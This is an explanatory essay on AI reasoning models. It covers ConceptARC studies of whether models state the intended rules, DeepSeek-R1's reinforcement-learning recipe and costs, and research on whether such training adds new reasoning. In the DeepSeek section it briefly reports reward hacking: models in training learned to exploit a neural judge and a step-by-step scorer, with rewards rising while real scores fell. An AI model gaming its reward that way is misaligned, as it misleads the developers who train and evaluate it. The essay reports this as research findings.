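Mitchell's group took up her question more directly by asking models to explain their answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which are simpler than ARC's and each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the group had reported that people substantially outperformed the programs of the day.

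For every puzzle, the models had to give an output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule used the concept the puzzle was designed around, an unintended rule fitted all the demonstrations without using that concept, and an incorrect rule did not fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude found this rule. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by each colour's number, and removed the first two. Its rule fits the demonstrations only by coincidence, because the numbers are just labels the testers chose for the colours. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line. Claude listed the least common colour numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

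| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python | Right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | – | about 7% |

(The models' scores are for medium effort and a single attempt. The last column comes from text runs in which the models could also use Python.)

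Given the tasks as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people who saw them as pictures, but more of its right answers than of theirs came with a rule the designers had not intended. Most of o3's still came with the intended rule, so the result does not show that o3 passed by exploiting coincidences.

The human figure is less certain than the others. The human answers came from an earlier study that recorded rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures, while the models saw numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people working from numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts, but they answer that claims of humanlike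 reasoning rested on scores from this same text format.

Classifying the rules involved judgment, and four raters who worked separately on a sample agreed about 85% of the time. The models' answers also varied between runs: when the researchers ran a subset of 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. A rule that a model writes next to its answer may not describe how it found the answer, although the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

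With images, the scores instead understated how well the models grasped the rules. Accuracy collapsed, and the models often got even the size of the grid wrong. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that the version of GPT-4 that could read images did substantially worse than the text version. But in the image runs with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles and drew the correct grid for only 29%, while the figures for Gemini were 24% and 6%. This gap fits Bober-Irizar's view that many ARC failures are not failures of reasoning.

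### Replacing the digits

A rule that depends on the numbers representing colours should stop working if those numbers are removed. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and & and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year after announcing o3. Its average over two runs on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set fell from 79% to 65%, and it also scored lower with symbols on ARC-AGI-2.

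The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted to the usual format because it had trained on ARC tasks. This is plausible, but grids of digits are common in code and tables, so a model that had never seen ARC might also read them more easily than grids of punctuation. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a model with no exposure to ARC, which would be hard to find because the puzzles have been online since 2019.

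GPT-5.2 also kept more than four fifths of its accuracy. When Kambhampati's group replaced the words in its block-stacking problems with random strings, o1-preview lost more than half its accuracy. The two tests are too different to compare precisely, but GPT-5.2 did not depend on the digits for most of its answers.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the hand-sorting of rules on the leading models of 2026, but two later studies tested the same idea automatically. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell reasoned that someone who has really learned a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. Each model had to do five more things with every rule:

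- write a Python program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

In ARC Prize's small example, one coloured cell spreads over a two-by-two grid. Working backwards from four 3s means drawing a grid with a single 3.

The three models named above produced the correct grid for 84% to 89% of the tasks. Gemini passed all five extra tests on about 58%, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. The researchers point out that part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five 59% of the time if the results were independent.

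The models' self-contradictions are more telling. The researchers looked at cases in which a model wrote a correct program for a rule but got another question about the same rule wrong. If the model had slightly misunderstood the rule, its wrong answer should have matched its own program, but this happened in only 21% of cases. The models could state a rule and then fail to apply it, much as o3 had with images.

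The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, and no model passed all five tests on them more than 8% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the new puzzles were probably harder than ARC-AGI-1, the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the only human check was that at least one of two or three team members could produce the correct grid. The study has no human scores on the five extra tests, so it can't show that people would have done better.

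*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten test grids, compared with three in ConceptARC, and a model that has worked out a puzzle's rule should get all ten right. The study tested only models that anyone can download, which are less capable than the best commercial ones. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids but all ten grids for only 23% of the puzzles.

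The model got all ten grids right on 23% of puzzles. That is low for a system that has learned the rules, but far above the roughly 1% expected if it had an independent 63% chance on each grid. It evidently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. It did best on concepts of position, such as finding the centre (83%), and worst on counting (33%) and on telling whether things are the same or different (36%).

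The eight language models in the study averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. But the new puzzles may also be harder. The new counting tasks, for example, require a more complicated kind of output.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside the model, as Mitchell had suggested in 2024. They recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations and checked whether puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity. In the middle layers, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% among puzzles whose grids looked alike, so appearance does not explain most of the similarity. It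 fell to 65% when the researchers grouped puzzles by the concepts that ConceptARC's designers had in mind. The model had formed some abstractions of its own, but the researchers did not test whether it uses them to solve the puzzles.

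## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 publishes a training recipe

OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1 and o3, which repeatedly hindered arguments about them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released two reasoning models that anyone could download, R1-Zero and R1, and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version, appeared in *Nature* that September with a long supplement on the data, costs and failed experiments. The recipe shows one way to build a model like o1, but OpenAI may have used a different one.

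### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but had not yet trained to hold a conversation. The researchers used a short prompt to tell the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. They gave no advice about how to reason, such as to check each step, because they wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

DeepSeek used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic to train the model's reasoning. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

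The researchers also chose not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a judge overrates. They saw this happen later when they used one to reward helpfulness, and the rewards kept rising while the model's scores on programming problems fell. A researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* said that people's preferences are subjective, which makes them less suited to this kind of training than mathematics and code.

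Some of the logic questions DeepSeek used for training were ciphers. Chollet's favourite example of what language models could not do had been a Caesar cipher with an unusual shift. A model's success on a critic's example is weaker evidence against the critic once developers have trained the model on that type of puzzle.

To turn rewards into learning, DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group:

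*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the first answer more likely and the other three less likely.

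If three of the four answers were right, each right answer would get only 0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to whichever outcome is unusual for that question. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

The quantity that training maximises, averaged over the group, is

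min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ) − *β* *D*

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. With *ε* at 0.2, for example, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one round brings no further gain, so a single lucky answer can't change the network too much. *D* measures how far the network has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

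PPO, an older algorithm that many developers used to train language models, needs a second network about as large as the model being trained. This network predicts how good an answer will be from the part written so far. DeepSeek's researchers considered this prediction especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later take back what it wrote. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it only compares finished answers.

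### What training changed

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that OpenAI had also used to test o1. In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues give a final figure of 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% with a majority vote, slightly more than the 83.3% that an early version of o1 reached, also with a majority vote.

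The rise from 15.6% overstates the gain over an ordinary finished model. V3, the chat model DeepSeek had made from the same base by conventional methods, scored 39.2%, though reinforcement learning still reached roughly twice that score.

Some of the AIME 2024 problems may also have been in the pretraining text, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems came out after DeepSeek had trained its models. The finished R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%. These scores are good evidence against memorized answers, but weaker evidence against ARC Prize's September charge of memorized reasoning, because competition problems often call for techniques familiar from earlier competitions.

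R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the training did not reward length. The model also began to recheck its work. In one algebra problem, it squared both sides of an equation twice, broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait," and started over. The researchers called this an "aha moment".

DeepSeek's researchers also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Part of this increase must come from longer answers. The pattern for "wait" is more interesting: the word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000.

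### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was poor at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages and saved an intermediate model after each. The table uses the scores from the *Nature* version.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | Everyday requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
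|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only, on V3-Base | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Retrained V3-Base on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, including rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

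According to the supplement, human annotators took part in the first of these stages by rewriting some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using these as examples, and people checked the results. This was mainly to make a better product. Users liked reasoning in the first person, so R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns.

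The 800,000 examples in the later stage came mostly from the model itself. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks.

Chollet had guessed in December that o3 depended on chains of thought from human experts. R1-Zero matched the early o1 on AIME without any. The readable examples at first lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the finished R1 still did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (79% against 88%) and on graduate-level science questions (72% against 76%). Chollet may still have been right about o3, but he was wrong if he meant that all such systems need human experts' chains of thought.

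R1-Zero started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on a large amount of human mathematics and code, including worked solutions, whereas AlphaZero taught itself from scratch. V3-Base's training data also included web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. A sceptic could therefore suspect that reinforcement learning merely brought out reasoning that the base model had copied from o1.

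DeepSeek tested this suspicion on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version given conventional post-training. The scores are low, but copying from o1 cannot explain the improvement. A researcher quoted in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, September 2025) considered the evidence "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning was enough for very high performance.

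### The trials of tree search and step-by-step scores

R1 also works without the tree search that Chollet had conjectured for o3. It writes one chain of thought from beginning to end, as Lambert thought o1 did. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as o1's 79.2%.

DeepSeek had tried and abandoned methods closer to Chollet's conjecture. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The researchers had trouble defining a step. Judging whether a step was correct was even harder, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels were too slow to produce in large numbers. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer. The process reward model helped choose among finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

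The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model mark off its reasoning steps, searched possible continuations using a second network that estimated their value, and trained both networks on the answers the search found. A chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, but possible continuations of a text multiply so quickly that DeepSeek had to limit how many the search could explore from any point, which sometimes left it stuck with a mediocre line of reasoning. The value network was also hard to train, and without good value estimates the model did not keep improving as AlphaGo had.

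Lambert had predicted roughly these difficulties before o3 came out. But one company's failures early in a project are limited evidence, and DeepSeek's researchers said the methods might still work for others. They also found that tree search could help at answer time if a good value network already existed. R1 meant that Chollet's conjecture was no longer needed to explain o1, but o3-preview did much better on ARC than either o1 or R1.

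### R1 on ARC-AGI-1

Mike Knoop published results for both models on the semi-private tasks in late January, in an analysis for ARC Prize.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Average tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium setting | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
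| o3-preview, lower setting | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |

R1 did about as well as o1's low setting, with a similar number of tokens and at a seventh of the price. On 100 tasks, a gap of five points could be luck. (Knoop's December list had put o1's high setting at 32%.)

The 60-point gap to o3-preview is too large to be luck, but it has several possible causes. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, while DeepSeek mentions no such training. o3-preview also generated six samples per puzzle, each about nine times as long as an R1 answer. OpenAI had presumably done more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek, too. R1's results do show that a model can excel at competition mathematics and still fail five out of six ARC puzzles. They fit well with what Marcus and ARC Prize had both said, that reasoning models would be strongest where developers could generate and check practice problems.

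Knoop thought R1-Zero mattered more than R1, because R1-Zero scored almost the same without any human-labelled reasoning. He found almost no incoherence in its reasoning on the ARC tasks, although DeepSeek had warned that it was hard to read. He concluded that expert labels are unnecessary for accurate, legible reasoning in fields where a computer can check the answers.

He still believed that human examples were needed to spread the ability to other fields. DeepSeek's later figures partly support him. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, R1-Zero scored 69%, below the 76% of the ordinary chat model V3, while R1 scored 84%. R1 improved on V3 more in law (from 55% to 67%) than in mathematics (from 84% to 94%), though mathematics had less room to improve. R1's later stages combined human-checked examples with more reinforcement learning, so the effect of the human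 examples can't be separated out from these figures.

Knoop also predicted that a scaled-up R1-Zero would beat ARC-AGI-1 without any human-labelled reasoning. Models have since come close to a perfect score, but their makers haven't disclosed enough about the training to show whether the models did so without human-labelled reasoning.

Knoop also made economic forecasts. Stock markets had fallen that week because investors thought cheap models would reduce demand for computing power. He expected demand to rise, because customers would pay for more computation at answer time to get reliable results. He added that every checked answer a customer paid for could become new training data, which might concentrate power in the companies with the most paying users.

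### Marcus, LeCun and Kambhampati on R1

Gary Marcus treated R1 mainly as an economic event. In *DeepSeek r1 is not smarter than earlier models, just trained more cheaply*, he argued that the model still made things up, was unreliable, and was expensive to run when it thought for a long time. He expected price wars to hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than the chip maker Nvidia. He thought DeepSeek had brought about "an economic revolution" without directly bringing anyone closer to AGI. In *The Spectator*, he called R1 a competitive, "though not fully adequate", alternative to o1.

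His headline is fair if the earlier model is o1, which R1 roughly matched, but wrong if it is V3, since the same base network scored twice as high on AIME after the new training. He had a better case on factual reliability, because the training had added little to the model's factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 answered 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for V3 and 47% for o1.

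Marcus also counted DeepSeek as a success for a forecast he had made in 2023 and 2024. He had argued that if the benefits of scaling up pure language models were running out, several companies would reach about the same level, none would have a lasting advantage, and they would have to compete on price. DeepSeek did catch up with o1 in about four months, but it did so by adopting a new method that greatly improved its model. Rivals can reach similar levels while they are all still improving, as well as when they are stuck at the same limit.

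Yann LeCun, who was still at Meta, wrote on social media that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who saw China overtaking the United States had misread the event. He argued that DeepSeek had benefited from open research and free software such as Meta's PyTorch, and that others could now build on DeepSeek's work. This view suited Meta, which gave away its own Llama models.

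Researchers quickly built on R1. DeepSeek itself used R1's answers to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, told Gibney that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", with researchers extending its methods beyond mathematics and coding. Knoop called R1 "nearly" open source because DeepSeek had released the finished networks but no way to reproduce them from scratch.

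R1 also bears on LeCun's technical objections to language models. He had argued that errors accumulate in long answers, but R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew, probably in part because it learned to notice mistakes and go back. R1 also put more effort into harder questions. In DeepSeek's test on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used under 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and over 18,000 on the hardest. LeCun's concern about errors still has some force, because R1 sometimes followed a wrong line of reasoning without recovering.

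Subbarao Kambhampati had long recommended pairing a language model that proposes solutions with a separate program that verifies them. In his view, training models like R1 builds the verifier's feedback into the model, so that its first proposal is more often right. On this account, the improvement comes mainly from checking answers during training, and the text the model writes before answering need not be a faithful record of its reasoning.

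The recipe supports him well. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the final answer and the response's format, not on the steps in between. DeepSeek's researchers also warned in the supplement that R1's vivid, human-sounding style of thinking mostly reflects their engineering choices and does not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. But the intermediate text clearly affects accuracy. A majority vote over 64 short answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single long answer.

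For AIME and simple voting, that comparison also supports Chollet's remark that more computation could not have turned GPT-4 into o3. But R1-Zero counts against his companion claim that "architecture is everything", because it has the same architecture as V3-Base and DeepSeek changed only the training. Whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable became a separate dispute later in 2025.

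### The scale underneath, and the $294,000 bill

Believers in scaling could reply that R1 depended on a very large base model, even though critics said that making models larger had stopped working. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first tried its recipe on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The recipe began to work well at 32 billion parameters.

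GRPO helps explain why. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers will include a correct one only about 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. A better base model succeeds more often and so gets far more useful feedback. The Qwen2-Math experiment suggests that a base model doesn't have to be large to benefit, since that model had only 7 billion parameters but improved because it had already had specialised pretraining in mathematics.

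DeepSeek also found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on examples from the much larger R1, compared with 47% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The cheap small reasoning models of 2025 therefore got much of their ability from a big one. DeepSeek concluded that going further might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This counts against anyone who took R1 to show that scale no longer mattered, but it is consistent with the view of critics who said that pretraining *alone* was reaching its limits.

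The published costs lead to a similar conclusion. DeepSeek priced its computing at $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total excludes the cost of training V3-Base. DeepSeek had estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, which many commentators mistakenly reported as the cost of R1. The reasoning stages therefore added only about 5% to the computing cost of V3.

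Together, the two figures cover only the runs that produced the released models, at a rental price. They exclude the cost of salaries, human annotators, and earlier experiments such as the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model and the abandoned work on tree search. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours. A competitor with those chips and a strong base model could probably have repeated the run in little more than a week, but one without a base model would have had to pay for the pretraining first.

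## 2025 to 2026: does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

After R1, critics could still argue that reinforcement learning raised scores only by making a model quicker to find answers it could already produce. If so, the base model would still set the limit, and this kind of training would eventually stop yielding gains.

The main evidence for this view came from Tsinghua University in April 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They tested open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on six mathematics benchmarks and on tests of programming and visual mathematics.

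The trained models easily beat the base models when each had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually outperformed them. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Model | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
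| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

Trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

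Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, or fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, did better. A Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits DeepSeek's finding that a small model gained more from R1's examples than from its own reinforcement learning.

### What pass@k counts

In the notation used earlier for o3's samples, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts is pass@256. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of being right, then

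pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. A model with a 60% chance scores practically 100%, so pass@256 barely distinguishes the two. It is useful for testing whether a model can reach an answer at all, but it is a poor measure of what a user would notice.

The formula also counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right one time in a thousand. The chance of at least one correct answer is 23% with 256 random guesses and 64% with 1,024. Models do not choose answers purely at random, but a bad argument can still end in the right number.

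Yue and colleagues knew about this problem, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 school-level word problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge.

Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two answers they print as examples of correct reasoning concerns the possessions of 900 townspeople. On its third try, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, so this is not a pure guess, but a teacher would not mark the working correct.

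### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that base models were getting credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought were right. A small model distilled from R1 judged each chain several times, and they checked some of its judgments by hand.

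A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model caught up with its trained version under ordinary pass@*k*, as Yue's group had found. Under the stricter count, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is the better evidence because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and disappeared on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike the training material.

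The paper also explains how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Sound chains earn more than this on average and unsound ones earn less, so training makes sound chains more common even though no program checks them. The argument fails on problems where a bad habit happens to give the right answer. It also doesn't settle whether the sound chains were new to the model or already present but rare.

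The judge is the weak point of the experiment. Since it learned from R1, it might prefer chains written in R1's thorough style.

### Longer training, and training on the right problems

Another reply was that other groups had stopped training too early. Researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, a method they called ProRL, and reported that this expanded what the model could solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts on some problems and reached a mixed verdict. That verdict is more credible because several people worked on both papers.

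Out of 3,404 problems, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Most of the 48 were outside mathematics. On a one-dimensional relative of the ARC puzzles, an earlier ProRL model still led its starting model at the largest number of attempts. More often, training made the model more reliable on problems that the starting model could already solve if given enough attempts. On hard graph-colouring problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

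Some of the losses may reflect fewer lucky guesses. With 8,192 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the starting model solved 93% and the earlier ProRL model solved 83%. Random guessing would solve nearly all of them with that many attempts, and a trained model whose final answers vary less is less likely to hit the right one by chance. ProRL also started from a model distilled from R1. That model had already learned a lot about reasoning, so it may have had less left to discover.

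*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation for the rest of the losses. Developers commonly sample about eight attempts per problem during training. If one is right, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is probably near one in eight, so its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it pushes the model towards repeating the solution it already produces most often, and the model loses rarer solutions to other problems as a result.

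Their measurements resemble those in Yue's table. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even in ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number dropped out of reach. A falling total can therefore hide real gains. (Failing 256 times does not make a problem impossible, since a model with a 0.1% chance would do so 77% of the time.)

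Under standard GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, a model learns nothing about correctness from a problem when all its attempts fail. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the weaker model's ability. They fine-tuned the weaker model on those solutions, continued with reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Because the missing ideas came from the stronger model, the result supports Yue's group on the limits of reinforcement learning alone. It also suggests that developers can overcome those limits with very little help from a stronger model.

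### Old skills in new combinations

The distinction between "finding old answers faster" and "new reasoning" does not hold for long problems. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of getting all 50 right is about one in 70,000, so it would probably fail all 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 95% per step, the chance becomes 7.7%, and 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success. The model can then solve a problem it would probably have failed before, without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that it explains how new abilities emerge from reinforcement learning.

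Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only practised separately. Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, *f* and *g*, but not the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and this ability carried over to new settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result on chains of algebra problems. A model that had seen two-part chains learned to handle three to five parts, but one that knew only the separate skills did not improve.

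Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer depends on what the model can already do before reinforcement learning. If it can carry out every step but never produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning has no success to reward. In experiments with three small models, a modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to overcome this, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled study from 2025, reports a similar pattern. Pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining, but did not improve when they were already familiar or much too hard.

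This is compatible with the critics' claims about novelty. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised one model's score on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%. But accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the test problems needed a different strategy from the training problems. Marcus had been describing roughly this pattern in neural networks since the 1990s.

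Studies of the models' internals have also reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right.

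### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when they rewarded its answers at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

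The most damaging explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers where training with spurious rewards switches Qwen from reasoning to recall.

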